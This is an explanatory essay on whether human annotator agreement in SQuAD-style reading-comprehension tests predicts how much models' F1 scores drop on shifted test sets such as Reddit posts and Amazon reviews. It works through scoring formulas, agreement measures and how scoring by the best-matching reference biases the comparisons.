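# Does annotator agreement on a question predict how far a question-answering model's score falls on a shifted test set?

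## The question and the terms it needs

Researchers test reading-comprehension models by giving them a passage and a question, then comparing their answers with people's answers to the same question. Several people, called annotators, usually answer each question, and *annotator agreement* is the degree to which their answers match. Models that score well on one such test often score lower when the passages come from another kind of text, and the size of the loss is hard to predict. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) reported in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* that models lost less on questions whose annotators agreed, which might help predict the loss.

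Two questions about the Normans in the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) show how annotators can agree or differ. The dataset's public browser, *SQuAD2.0*, which takes its title from a later release, lists three people's answers to each. All three answered "Catholicism" to "What was the Norman religion?" For "What religion were the Normans", two answered "Catholic" and one answered "Catholic orthodoxy". The questions belong to different paragraphs. The first paragraph contains the word "Catholicism", which annotators could simply copy. The second has the phrase "the Catholic orthodoxy into which they assimilated", so the annotators differed about where the answer stops, not about the history. If a model gets both questions right, does the split among the annotators make it more likely to fail on questions like the second when the passages are product reviews instead of encyclopedia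 articles?

### SQuAD and its annotators

SQuAD tests *extractive* question answering. The answer to every question is a span, an unbroken stretch of words in the passage, and the model has to find where it starts and ends. The model isn't given answers to choose from and doesn't write its own.

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built SQuAD from 536 articles drawn at random from 10,000 prominent English Wikipedia pages. The dataset holds 107,785 question-answer pairs. They put 80 per cent of the articles into a training set and 10 per cent each into a development set and a test set. Their paper describes version 1.0, but Miller and colleagues worked with version 1.1, which has 10,570 questions in the development set and 9,533 in the test set. The test set is not public, so any question-by-question analysis has to use the development set.

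Paid workers from the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk produced the questions and answers in two rounds. In the first, one worker read a paragraph, wrote up to five questions about it and highlighted the answer to each. The interface encouraged workers to use their own words and disabled copying from the paragraph. In the second, for the development and test sets, other workers saw the paragraphs and questions without the original answers and selected the shortest span that answered each question. Every question received at least two additional answers. Workers who found no answer in the paragraph could submit the question without marking one, and at least one worker did so for 2.6 per cent of the questions.

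One of the three answers to a typical question comes from the person who wrote the question and knew what it was meant to ask. The other two come from people who had to work that out, at a recommended pace of five questions in two minutes, or 24 seconds each.

Rajpurkar and colleagues collected the extra answers to estimate human performance and make the scoring more robust, not to predict a model's losses. Using agreement to predict those losses appeals to evaluators because the data already exist. Newer evaluations have such data too. *STABLEVAL* (2026) reports that MT-Bench, a benchmark on which people judge chatbots' replies, has about seven human judgements for each of 960 replies, and that the judges were unanimous on only 16.6 per cent of the replies.

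Where such answers are missing, they are cheap to buy. At the pace and the $9 an hour that Rajpurkar and colleagues set, each additional answer cost six cents in wages. Miller and colleagues allowed a full minute per question and paid $9.60 an hour, or sixteen cents per answer. Before running a model on a new kind of text, an evaluator could collect a few thousand answers on that text and check how well they match. If agreement does predict the drop in score, this would be a useful early warning.

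### How an answer earns its score

Each human answer is a *reference answer*. Two measures compare a model's answer with the reference answers. Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and software, provides the official scoring script for version 1.1. The script first normalises both answers by converting them to lower case and removing punctuation, extra spaces and the articles "a", "an" and "the".

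*Exact match* (EM) is the share of questions on which the model's normalised answer is identical to at least one normalised reference. *F1* gives partial credit for shared words, regardless of their order. For one model answer and one reference, precision P is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference, and recall R is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the answer. F1 is the harmonic mean of P and R, 2PR / (P + R), or zero if the answer and reference share no words.

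With several references, the script keeps only the best result. Write S for the test set, p for a passage, q for a question, a₁ to aₙ for its reference answers, f(p, q) for the model's answer and v for the F1 of a single pair. Then, summing over all questions in S,

F1(f) = (1/|S|) · Σ maxᵢ v(aᵢ, f(p, q))

EM has the same form, with v replaced by a function that equals 1 when the two answers are identical and 0 otherwise. The script multiplies both scores by 100.

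For example, one SQuAD question asks who the Normans' main enemy was in Italy, the Byzantine Empire and Armenia. Its three reference answers are "Seljuk Turks", "the Seljuk Turks" and the longer "the Pechenegs, the Bulgars, and especially the Seljuk Turks". If a model answers "especially the Seljuk Turks", normalisation removes "the" from this answer and leaves three words.

Two of the model's three words match the reference "Seljuk Turks", so P = 2/3. Both of the reference's words appear in the model's answer, so R = 1. The F1 is 2 × (2/3) × 1 / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8. Normalisation removes the article from "the Seljuk Turks", so that reference also gives 0.8. The long reference has six words after normalisation, including all three of the model's, so P = 1, R = 3/6 = 1/2, and the F1 is 0.67. The maximum is 0.8, so the model scores 80 points for this question. It scores 0 on exact match because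 its answer isn't identical to any of the three references.

The score uses the maximum so that a model does not lose points when its answer matches one reasonable annotator's but not another's. This also makes the score depend on how varied the references are, which is awkward when studying that variety.

People also lose points under these rules. Rajpurkar and colleagues treated the second answer to each test question as a model's prediction and scored it against the other answers. Humans scored 77.0 on exact match and 86.8 on F1. Most of the mismatches involved inessential words. For example, one person marked "monsoon trough" and another marked "movement of the monsoon trough".

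### Shift, drop and agreement group

A *natural distribution shift* is a change in where the test material comes from, without anyone altering the material to cause errors. Miller and colleagues produced such shifts by repeating the SQuAD procedure on fresh Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. In an adversarial shift, someone alters the material to cause errors, for example by adding a misleading sentence to the passage and keeping whichever version lowers the model's score most.

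The material can change considerably even when the procedure stays the same. Hugging Face also displays the opening rows of the Amazon set, which include a review praising a lipstick holder. When asked "What is the product?", all three annotators marked "holder". When asked "What does it fit nicely?", they marked three different spans, differing in whether they included "etc" and the verb. Another review complains about a coffee maker. When asked whether the reviewer recommends the product, the annotators marked "I'll never use the dang thing again", "not" and "don't buy this". All three plainly meant no, but the review contains no span that simply reads "no", so each picked a different substitute.

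The *drop* is a model's score on the original test set minus its score on the shifted one. A model with an F1 of 90 on SQuAD and 78 on reviews has a drop of 12 points. Not all of a drop need come from the shift, and Miller and colleagues split the gap between two test sets into three parts:

- The adaptivity gap arises because developers have chosen their models partly by their results on the original test set, which can flatter the original score.
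- The distribution gap is the effect of the change in source, and it is the part that matters here.
- The generalisation gap is the luck of the draw in sampling the new questions. It is usually small for a whole test set: on the new Wikipedia set, with 7,938 questions, the 95 per cent confidence intervals averaged about 0.6 F1 points either way.

An *agreement group* is all the questions in a test set with the same level of annotator agreement. Miller and colleagues grouped questions by how many annotators gave identical answers after text normalisation. "What was the Norman religion?" goes into the group with three matching answers, and a very similar question goes into the group with two. The lowest group includes questions such as the one about the origins of the Raoulii family, which received the answers "Norman mercenary", "an Italo-Norman named Raoul" and "descended from an Italo-Norman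 named Raoul".

Small differences in wording can decide which group a question falls into. With the scoring script's normalisation, which removes articles but not prepositions, "Saracens" and "the Saracens" count as the same answer, but "1041" and "in 1041" do not. The number of annotators also varies. Some questions in the Amazon set have only two answers, so two matching answers can come from three annotators who split two to one, or from a *unanimous question* (one to which all the annotators gave the same answer) that had only two annotators.

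### Three claims under one phrase

"Agreement predicts the drop" can mean at least three things.

(a) Models score lower on low-agreement questions than on high-agreement ones, in any test set.

(b) Under a shift, models' scores fall further on low-agreement questions than on high-agreement ones.

(c) A shifted test set with less agreement produces a larger overall drop.

These are easy to confuse, and the table below uses invented numbers to show why confusing them is a mistake. It gives an imaginary model's F1 on an original test set and on three shifted sets, X, Y and Z. For simplicity, each set has only two agreement groups.

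| Test set | Share of low-agreement questions | F1, high agreement | F1, low agreement | F1, overall | Overall drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 95 | 75 | 91 | – |
| X | 50% | 85 | 65 | 75 | 16 |
| Y | 20% | 90 | 60 | 84 | 7 |
| Z | 40% | 94 | 72 | 85.2 | 5.8 |

Claim (a) holds in every row. Claim (b) fails on X, where both groups lose ten points. The overall drop on X is sixteen points. The other six come from the change in proportions, because half of X's questions belong to the group on which the model was already weaker. Someone who saw only X and Y would think (c) was confirmed, since X has less agreement and the larger drop.

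Z doesn't fit the pattern, because it has less agreement than Y but a smaller drop. Low-agreement questions still lose three times as many points as high-agreement ones in both sets. The passages in Z might be closer to what the model trained on, in which case both groups would lose few points and the share of low-agreement questions would hardly affect the drop. Claim (b) can also hold without (a). For example, a model might score 85 on both groups of the original set and then lose more on one of them after the shift.

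Checking claim (a) requires only one test set, provided it has several answers per question. Checking (b) requires an original and a shifted test set, with questions grouped by agreement in the same way. For (c), each test set is one observation, so four new sets give four data points, even if each contains thousands of questions.

They also serve different purposes. An evaluator can use (a) to decide which of a model's answers a person should double-check, and can also use (b) if the model will be run on unfamiliar text. The early warning for a new source depends on (c), and would use a few thousand answers that people gave before any model ran. Miller and colleagues reported a version of (b), in which scores dropped proportionally less on questions with higher agreement.

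## The direct test on four new SQuAD test sets

By 2020, developers had spent about four years competing on the SQuAD leaderboard, a public ranking of models by their scores on a hidden test set. Miller and colleagues wanted to know whether the high scores came partly from tuning to that one set of questions, and whether models would do as well on other kinds of text. Most of their paper deals with those two problems. Annotator agreement appears only in one appendix figure, which the main text never refers to. The results describe models from 2016 to about 2019.

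### Changing the text and keeping the procedure

Miller and colleagues had to keep everything except the text the same to measure the effect of new text. They got the original code from SQuAD's creators and used the same interface, instructions, worker qualifications and cleaning steps. They also chose passages that matched SQuAD's in length.

The new Wikipedia set uses 48 articles that do not appear in SQuAD's training or development sets but come from the same list of 10,000 prominent pages. The New York Times set uses articles from 2015. Newspaper paragraphs are short, so the researchers joined some together. For the Reddit set, they took posts from January 2016, put each title in front of its post and replaced every link with a placeholder. The Amazon set uses reviews of home and kitchen products. Each Wikipedia article supplied about 165 questions, compared with about five for each Reddit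 post or Amazon review.

The procedure differed from SQuAD's in two ways. The researchers hired workers directly through Amazon Mechanical Turk, because the platform SQuAD's creators had used no longer existed. They also limited each job to five paragraphs instead of a whole article, because workers preferred shorter jobs. The new Wikipedia set helps check the effect of these changes, since its text is the same kind as SQuAD's. Models scored only 1.5 F1 points lower there on average, and 95 per cent of them came within 2.7 points of their original scores. The changes in procedure therefore explain little of the much larger drops on Reddit and Amazon. This small drop also means that years of competition had barely inflated the original scores.

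The same procedure can still produce different kinds of question for different texts. One worker asked whether a reviewer recommended a lipstick holder, a kind of question that wouldn't come up for a Wikipedia article on the Normans. The drop in scores on the Amazon test set therefore reflects both the questions that reviews prompt and the unfamiliar prose. The different questions may also change how often annotators agree.

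Three of the authors provided a human baseline. They first practised on 500 training questions each, comparing their answers with the references to learn how much detail SQuAD answers usually include. They then answered about 1,000 questions from each new set and from SQuAD's development set. The crowd workers had no practice and received no feedback, so the authors' scores are a better guide to how well a careful reader can do.

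### What the models lost

Miller and colleagues ran over 100 leaderboard models on the new sets, with the same settings as in their original submissions. Their F1 scores on SQuAD had ranged from 54.7 to 95.1. The models included neural networks designed specifically for reading comprehension, such as BiDAF, and newer models pretrained on large amounts of general text, such as BERT and XLNet.

The table gives the average drops and describes the straight line that the researchers fitted to the models' F1 scores, with SQuAD on the horizontal axis and the new set on the vertical.

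| New test set | Articles, posts or reviews | Questions | Average F1 drop | Average EM drop | Slope of F1 line | R² of F1 line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 48 | 7,938 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| New York Times | 797 | 10,065 | 3.8 | 5.75 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Reddit | 1,969 | 9,803 | 14.0 | 20.0 | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| Amazon | 1,909 | 9,885 | 17.4 | 24.8 | 1.36 | 0.89 |

Exact match fell further than F1 on every set. On the new Wikipedia set, it fell three times as far as F1, which suggests that many of the additional errors there were in where the answer starts or stops.

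The slope is the number of points by which scores on the new set typically rise for each extra point on SQuAD. A model that leads another by 10 points on SQuAD will typically lead it by about 13.6 points on Amazon, so its drop is 3.6 points smaller. R², the share of the variation in the new scores that the line accounts for, is high for all four sets. A model's SQuAD score therefore predicts its score on a new set well, but only if the line for that set is already known. SQuAD scores alone don't show that the typical loss will be four points on newspaper articles and seventeen on product reviews. Annotator agreement would be useful if it could predict these losses in advance.

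Some models are far from the line. Conductor-net and AVIQA v2, which each combine several models, both scored 85.5 F1 on SQuAD, but Conductor-net lost 23.2 points on the Amazon set and AVIQA v2 lost 15.2. XLNet lost 10.7 points on the New York Times set, while XLNet-123, a variant with almost the same SQuAD score, lost 2.2.

Extra training data sometimes helped. Delphi, which was trained on five other question-answering datasets as well as SQuAD, lost 6.9 points on the Amazon test set, while SpanBERT, which had almost the same SQuAD score, lost 9.9. But many of the other models with extra training data lost about as much as those without it.

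All these models answered the same questions and were scored against the same reference answers, so annotator agreement can't explain the differences between them unless low-agreement questions hurt some models more than others. At most, it can help explain why a typical model's score falls more on one test set, or on one group of questions, than on another.

### The agreement figure

The appendix section "Does Annotator Agreement Correlate with Performance Drops?" consists of one figure and its caption. The figure has a panel for each new test set. Miller and colleagues plotted each model's scores separately for the three agreement groups. The horizontal axis shows F1 on the original SQuAD, and the vertical axis shows F1 on the new set. A diagonal line marks equal scores, so a point's distance below the line is the model's drop.

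According to the caption, agreement "roughly corresponds to question difficulty (and ambiguity)". The researchers reason that annotators usually agree on clear, simple questions and give more varied answers to subtle or ambiguous ones. They report that on every new test set, the models had "proportionally smaller drops" on questions with higher agreement.

The paper has no table of drops by agreement group, no count of the questions in each group and no statistical test of the trend. It also doesn't define "proportionally". A five-point fall is about 5 per cent of a starting score of 95, but about 8 per cent of a starting score of 60. Without figures for each group, a reader can't tell whether low-agreement questions lost more points or lost a similar number from a lower starting score.

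The large number of models makes the figure look stronger than it is, because their results are not independent. All of the models answered the same questions, and the high R² values show that their scores rise and fall together. If the low-agreement questions in the Reddit set happened to be unusually hard, nearly every model would do badly on them.

The horizontal axis also has a problem. The caption refers to SQuAD's hidden test set, whose questions the researchers could not have grouped by agreement. They write elsewhere that they used the public development set for analysis. If they did so here, they could have split the original scores by agreement too, and using the development set would have made little difference, because most models score about the same on the two original sets. But they might have used each model's overall test score for all three groups. The figure would then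 show that models score lower on low-agreement questions, not that their scores fall further on those questions when the test set changes.

It remains unclear whether the researchers split the original scores. Miller's 2022 doctoral dissertation, *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reprints the figure with the horizontal axis labelled "Original Wikipedia F1", which fits either method. Both axes run from 40 to 100, which would leave room for low original scores in the low-agreement group, but low scores on the new sets could also explain that range.

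Miller also described the result more strongly in the dissertation, writing that agreement between human answers "controlled" the size of the gap and that researchers could vary the gap by varying agreement. The dissertation chapter covers only 25 models, with average drops of 3.0 points on the New York Times set, 12.6 on Reddit and 14.0 on Amazon. The abstract for the study's July 2020 conference talk gives the same three averages (SlidesLive, 2020), so the chapter probably describes an earlier version of the study. The version with over 100 models does not contain the stronger statement.

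The word "controlled" is hard to justify because the researchers sorted existing questions by annotator agreement rather than varying the agreement and measuring how the drop changed. Questions on which annotators disagree may differ in other ways. They may have longer answers, for example, or require more inference, and either could make models' scores fall more on unfamiliar text.

### Could a different mix of questions explain the drops?

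For several other features of the questions, Miller and colleagues went further than a figure. They checked how much of each drop could come from a change in the mix of questions, using a method known as reweighting. For each model, they calculated F1 on every category of question in SQuAD's development set. They then averaged those scores again, using the proportions of the new set:

predicted F1 = Σ w(g) · s(g)

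Here s(g) is the model's F1 on category g in SQuAD, w(g) is the share of the new set's questions in that category, and the sum runs over all categories. In the researchers' example, a model scores 100 on answers that are noun phrases and 75 on answers that are places. If SQuAD contained equal numbers of each, the model would score 87.5. On a new set with 30 per cent noun phrases and 70 per cent places, the predicted score would be 82.5, so the change in mix would explain a drop of five points. Any further loss must come from lower scores within the categories.

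On Reddit, where the average drop was 14.0 points, the three main tests explained very little:

- **Answer type.** Software sorted the answers into dates, people, locations, adjective phrases and so on. Changes in the proportions predicted a loss of two to three points.
- **Syntactic divergence.** This measures how far the grammatical structure of the question differs from that of the sentence containing the answer. It predicted a loss of 1.9 points.
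- **Reasoning type.** The researchers labelled 192 questions from each set by hand, according to what a reader needs to do to find the answer. The predicted scores were almost the same as the original ones.

These figures can't be added, because a question's answer type and its grammar are related. Even their sum would leave about nine of the fourteen points lost on Reddit unexplained. Most of the loss came from models doing worse on questions in familiar categories.

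The result for reasoning type is less certain than the other two. Questions that require world knowledge to connect their wording to the passage made up 8.3 per cent of SQuAD and 20.3 per cent of Reddit, a difference that could plausibly lower scores. But the SQuAD figure represents only 16 of 192 questions, so each model's original score in this category depends on 16 answers. Averaging over many models doesn't solve this, because they all answered the same 16 questions.

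The researchers also tried reweighting by the number of words and sentences in a passage, but neither explained the drops. They did not report reweighting by annotator agreement, although the method was well suited to it. That test would have measured the *mix effect*, the part of a drop caused by the shifted set having a different share of questions in each agreement group.

With two groups, the mix effect equals the increase in the share of low-agreement questions multiplied by the difference between the groups' original scores. If that difference were 20 points, as in the invented example in the previous section, the share of low-agreement questions would have to rise by 87 percentage points to explain all 17.4 points lost on Amazon. If the difference were 40 points, the share would still have to rise by almost 44 percentage points. A smaller rise could explain part of the drop, but the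 rest would have to come from lower scores within the groups.

### People and models across the four sets

Miller and colleagues asked in their discussion why models did so well on the New York Times set and so much worse on Reddit and Amazon, but left the question open. Agreement might explain the difference if, as claim (c) in the previous section holds, a test set with less human agreement produces a larger drop. The human baseline allows a rough check, because an author's F1 measures how closely a practised reader's answers match the crowd workers' answers.

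| New test set | Average drop for the three authors (F1) | Average drop for the models (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| New York Times | 0.1 | 3.8 |
| Reddit | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Amazon | 3.0 | 17.4 |

The authors' answers matched the crowd workers' almost equally well on the new Wikipedia and Amazon sets, yet the models' scores fell more than eleven times as far on Amazon. The New York Times set doesn't fit the claim either, because the authors did as well there as on SQuAD, but the models' scores fell further than on new Wikipedia.

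The individual scores show a similar pattern. One author lost 2.4 points on new Wikipedia and 2.3 on Amazon, another lost 2.5 on both, and the third lost 3.2 on new Wikipedia and 4.4 on Amazon. Each score has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 1.6 points either way, so the averages of 2.7, 2.9 and 3.0 are too close to rank. The low figure for the New York Times set is more convincing, since all three people lost least there.

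The authors' original scores come from the development set, while the models' come from the hidden test set. Most models score about the same on both, so this difference can't explain a gap between 3 points and 17.

The researchers also concluded from the human scores that having more questions with faulty or arguable reference answers could not fully explain the models' drop on Amazon product reviews. Even a perfect reader would lose points on such questions, but people lost only 3 points on Amazon, far fewer than the models. If bad or inconsistent references lowered models' scores as much as people's, they would explain about a sixth of the models' drop on Amazon and a fifth on Reddit. Hand-cleaning the data changed the models' average score on Amazon by only 0.09 points.

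None of this disproves claim (c). Across the four sets, the drop in the authors' scores and the drop in the models' scores have a correlation of 0.54, but with only four points it would have to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The comparison does show that model scores can fall by very different amounts on sets where humans perform similarly, which is a problem for anyone hoping to use human performance as a warning.

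An author's F1 also measures annotator agreement only indirectly. The score counts only the closest reference, so more varied references give the author more answers to match. The crowd workers could therefore agree much less on Amazon than on new Wikipedia without the difference showing up in the table.

The hand-labelled questions allow a second rough comparison. Miller and colleagues marked 1.6 per cent of the SQuAD sample as ambiguous, 3.6 per cent of new Wikipedia and 1.0 per cent of Amazon. With 192 questions in each sample, that is only three, seven and two questions, too few to rank the sets. Still, there is no sign that the Amazon reviews produced an unusual number of ambiguous questions.

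A direct test would count the questions in each agreement group for every set. The data are public. Hugging Face displays the annotators' separate answers for the Amazon set, and SQuAD's development set is available in the same form. Among the first 29 Amazon questions, which come from seven reviews, eleven have three matching answers after normalisation, ten have two and eight have none. These are the opening rows, not a random sample, so they are weak evidence about the whole set. They do suggest that a change of text could lower agreement by leading to more yes-or-no questions. Ten of the 29 are yes-or-no questions, like the one about the coffee maker, and these include six of the eight with no matching answers.

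## Measuring agreement and scoring answers with the same annotations

To count the questions in each agreement group, an analyst needs a rule that turns several people's answers into one agreement score. The same answers also serve as the references for scoring the model. Using them for both purposes can subtly distort comparisons between groups.

### An agreement score for each question

Rajpurkar and colleagues give "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough" as an example of a harmless mismatch. Suppose two annotators marked the short phrase and a third marked the long one. Normalisation removes "the", which leaves two words in the short answer and four in the long one. Agreement among the three answers can be measured in at least four ways.

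| Measure | Result for this question | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Number of identical answers after normalisation | 2 of 3 | Repeating the SQuAD study, or any data with a fixed number of annotators |
| Share of annotators giving the commonest answer | 0.67 | Data in which the number of annotators varies |
| Mean pairwise F1 | 0.78 | Spans, where people often differ about where the answer stops |
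| Entropy over clusters of equivalent answers | 0 or 0.92 bits | Many annotators, or answers in people's own words |

Miller and colleagues used the count of matching answers, which is easy to check by eye. It works badly when some questions have more annotators than others, since two matching answers out of two show more agreement than two out of six. Dividing by the number of annotators helps, but the share of matching answers still can't fall below a half with two annotators or a third with three.

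Mean pairwise F1 is the average of the F1 scores for every pair of answers. The two short answers match completely, and each scores 0.67 against the long one, so the mean is (1 + 0.67 + 0.67) / 3 = 0.78. Adding annotators makes this average more precise without systematically raising or lowering it. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, used the same measure on five SQuAD models that differed only in their random starting points. The mean was 90.4 on the development set and 41.2 on passages and questions made of random words.

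Pairwise F1 counts only shared words, so the three annotators who said in different words that a reviewer did not recommend a coffee maker would get a mean of zero. F1 can also be high for a wrong answer. *Tomayto, Tomahto: Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) cites a question about two classes of computing problem for which the correct answer is "NP is not equal to co-NP". The wrong answer "P is not equal to NP" has an F1 above 0.8 against it. F1 also depends on length. An extra word lowers the F1 of a one-word answer to 0.67, but that of a ten-word answer only to 0.95.

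Entropy avoids the dependence on wording if someone first sorts the answers into clusters with the same meaning. It is then

H = −Σ p(c) · log₂ p(c)

where p(c) is the share of annotators in cluster c. H is zero when everyone is in one cluster and rises as the answers spread out, so a high value means low agreement. If either phrase would answer the monsoon question, there is one cluster and H is 0. If the movement matters, the clusters contain two thirds and one third of the annotators, and H is 0.92 bits.

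With three annotators, entropy adds little unless answers are clustered by meaning. If each distinct string is its own cluster, the annotators can only all agree, split 2–1 or all differ, and the count, the most common answer's share and the entropy all rank these patterns in the same order. With more annotators, entropy can distinguish splits that have the same share. If five annotators split 3–2 or 3–1–1, the most common answer has a share of 0.6 in both cases, but the entropy is 0.97 bits for the first split and 1.37 bits for the second.

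Clustering answers by meaning can move a question from the lowest agreement group to the highest. Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026), in *SAGE-QA*, quote a SQuAD question whose answer is a round trip through all the sites in Milan. One annotator marked just that phrase, another included the trip's maximum length, and a third included both the length and the words "asking for". No two strings match, so the question falls into the lowest agreement group. Its mean pairwise F1 is 0.72, a little below the monsoon question's 0.78, and a reader who considers the length inessential would put all three answers in one cluster.

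Bulian and colleagues define a good replacement as an answer that keeps all the relevant information in the original and adds nothing misleading or excessive. One answer can be a good replacement for another without the reverse being true. Their raters accepted "a very robust and flexible simplification of a computer" in place of "a computer", but the reverse swap would lose information. An analyst who uses this definition to cluster equivalent answers should therefore require each answer in a pair to be a good replacement for the other.

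Even the simple count can be informative. When Miller and colleagues hand-cleaned two of their sets, they automatically accepted questions on which all three annotators agreed and inspected some of the others. The published totals allow a rough estimate of how common unanimous questions were:

- On new Wikipedia, they inspected 1,894 questions, removed 85 and ended with 5,574. Subtracting the 1,809 that survived inspection leaves 3,765 unanimous questions, or 47.4 per cent of the full set.
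- On Amazon, they inspected 1,839, removed 46 and ended with 6,471. That leaves 4,678, or 47.3 per cent.

These percentages assume that the cleaned sets kept every unanimous question. If the researchers instead cleaned only part of each set, unanimous questions would make up about 67 per cent of that part on new Wikipedia and 72 per cent on Amazon. Either way, unanimous questions are at least about as common on Amazon as on new Wikipedia, yet the models lost far more points on Amazon. This counts against the idea that a shortage of unanimous questions caused the Amazon drop.

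### Why Fleiss' kappa describes a dataset

Researchers often summarise agreement with a coefficient that corrects for chance. A common choice for three or more annotators is Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of annotator pairs that agree, averaged over all items. Pₑ is the share that would agree if annotators picked labels at random, in proportion to how often each label occurs in the whole dataset.

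*Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) studied whether translated tests are a good substitute for tests written in the local language. For each of five Nordic and Baltic languages, three native speakers labelled 100 exam questions according to whether they required knowledge of a particular culture. The Danish questions came from citizenship and residence tests, and 277 of their 300 labels were "culturally sensitive". All three annotators agreed on 84 per cent of the Danish questions, but kappa was only 0.25.

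Kappa is low here because the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ, is high. The two labels have shares of 0.923 and 0.077, so annotators who guessed in those proportions would agree 86 per cent of the time (Pₑ = 0.923² + 0.077² = 0.858). Pairs of real annotators agreed 89.3 per cent of the time, so κ = (0.893 − 0.858) / (1 − 0.858) = 0.25. The Norwegian annotators agreed unanimously on only 65 per cent of questions but had a higher kappa, 0.44, because their labels were more evenly divided.

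Kappa is useful for checking whether annotators can reliably tell two kinds of item apart across a dataset, but it doesn't work as a score for one question because Pₑ depends on all the other questions. For example, if three people split two to one on a question, one of the three pairs agrees, so P = 1/3. The formula then gives about −3.7 with the Danish chance term but about −0.9 with the Estonian one, even though the answers are equally divided in both cases. Within one dataset, correcting for chance wouldn't change how questions rank by their share of agreeing pairs.

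Chance also matters much less for spans than for labels. A 120-word passage contains 7,260 possible spans, and two people choosing at random would almost never pick the same one. Other dataset-level coefficients can avoid the odd Danish result. Thellmann and colleagues also report Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to lopsided labels, and it was 0.88 for the Danish data. But these coefficients do not sort questions by agreement either.

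### Disagreement can raise a model's score

Suppose a model answers "movement of the monsoon trough". If all three annotators marked "monsoon trough", half of the model's four words (not counting "the") match and both of the reference's words appear, so F1 is 0.67 and exact match is 0. If one annotator had marked the longer phrase instead, the model would score 1 on both measures. That one choice would move the question out of the unanimous group and raise the model's score, even though the passage, the question and the model's answer stayed the same.

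This happens because the scoring formula takes the maximum over the references, so an extra reference can raise a score but never lower it. With three annotators, the model can match only one string on a unanimous question but any of three on a question in the lowest agreement group. Low-agreement questions are therefore scored more leniently. If models still score lower on them, as in claim (a), the measured gap is smaller than it would be under equally strict scoring.

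Bulian and colleagues show how large this effect can be. They scored three models on SQuAD's development set, first with one reference per question and then with all available references (three on average, and up to six).

| Model | F1, one reference | F1, all references | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 73.3 | 80.8 | 7.5 |
| XLNet | 86.6 | 94.2 | 7.5 |
| LUKE | 87.3 | 95.0 | 7.7 |

The gain is about twice the average drop that Miller and colleagues found on the New York Times set. It comes entirely from questions where annotators differed, because adding an identical reference answer can't change the maximum score. If annotators gave identical answers to half of the questions, the other half would have gained about 15 points on average.

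Some of this cancels out when an analyst compares the same agreement group in two test sets. With three annotators throughout, every question in the lowest group has three distinct references, whether it comes from Wikipedia or Amazon. But three references that differ by only a word cover fewer of the answers a model might give than three unrelated phrases do. If the original set has more annotators per question than the shifted one, the additional references raise its scores and make the drop look larger. In a comparison of whole sets, lower agreement on the shifted set gives it more distinct references, which raise its scores and hide some of the drop.

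Cleaning the reference answers can also change both measured agreement and model scores. During their manual check, Miller and colleagues removed individual answers from 444 new Wikipedia questions and 282 Amazon questions. Removing an outlying answer can make the remaining annotators look unanimous, and it can remove the answer that a model had matched. Researchers should therefore recalculate the agreement groups after any cleaning and compare the scores from before and after.

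### A human baseline with a fixed result

An evaluator might want to know whether people also do worse on low-agreement questions, and the cheapest check is to score one annotator's answer against the others', as Rajpurkar and colleagues did. For a French counterpart to SQuAD, *FQuAD* (2020) describes holding out each of the three answers in turn and averaging the three results. For a whole test set this is a reasonable summary of how well people match. Within agreement groups, the exact-match score is settled before anyone looks at the data:

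- On a unanimous question, the held-out answer always matches, so human exact match is 100 per cent.
- When two answers match, either of them succeeds when held out and the odd one fails, so the average is two thirds.
- When no answers match, the result is always zero.

These figures would be the same for encyclopedia articles, product reviews or nonsense. The human drop within each group is always zero, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that people handle the shift perfectly. F1 allows slightly more variation, since the monsoon answers average 0.89 when each is held out in turn, but it is still 1 for every unanimous question.

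The same arithmetic affects scores for whole sets. With three answers per question, human exact match equals the share of questions where all three answers match plus two thirds of the share where only two match. FQuAD reports human exact match of 78.4 per cent on its first test questions and 74.1 per cent on a later batch, and takes this as proof that the later questions were harder. The drop shows that agreement fell, which could have been caused by harder questions or by longer answers with less obvious boundaries.

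### Separating the grouping from the scoring

One remedy is to use three annotators' answers to determine a question's agreement group and three other people's answers as references. At the sixteen cents per answer that Miller and colleagues paid, three more answers for every question in SQuAD's development set and the four new sets would cost about $23,000 in wages. A cheaper version uses the existing answers. Two determine whether the question counts as "matching" or "differing", the third is the only reference, and the analyst rotates the roles and averages the results. This leaves two groups instead of three, and the grouping is noisier because it depends on a single pair of answers.

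Using separate annotators fixes the circular human baseline, because a new person's answer no longer determines the group in which it is judged. The marking is still generous, because if the first three people chose different spans for a question, the next three probably will too, and the model will again have more strings to match.

The obvious fix is to give every question the same number of distinct references, which has to be one because a unanimous question has only one. The analyst can pick a reference at random for each question or, for a more precise estimate, average the model's score over all the references instead of taking the best.

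Other reading tests already use a compromise. *QuAC* (2018), in which people ask a series of questions about a passage, has five references per question. Because the maximum F1 varied considerably with the number of references, *QuAC* leaves out one reference at a time, takes the maximum over the rest and averages the results, for both models and humans. *CJRC* (2019), a test on Chinese court documents, uses the same method.

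The table applies the three rules to the monsoon example. "Unanimous" means all three annotators marked the short phrase, and "split" means one marked the long phrase.

| Scoring rule (F1) | Model gives long answer, unanimous | Model gives long answer, split | Model gives short answer, unanimous | Model gives short answer, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best match over all references | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
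| Leave one out, then average | 0.67 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average over all references | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

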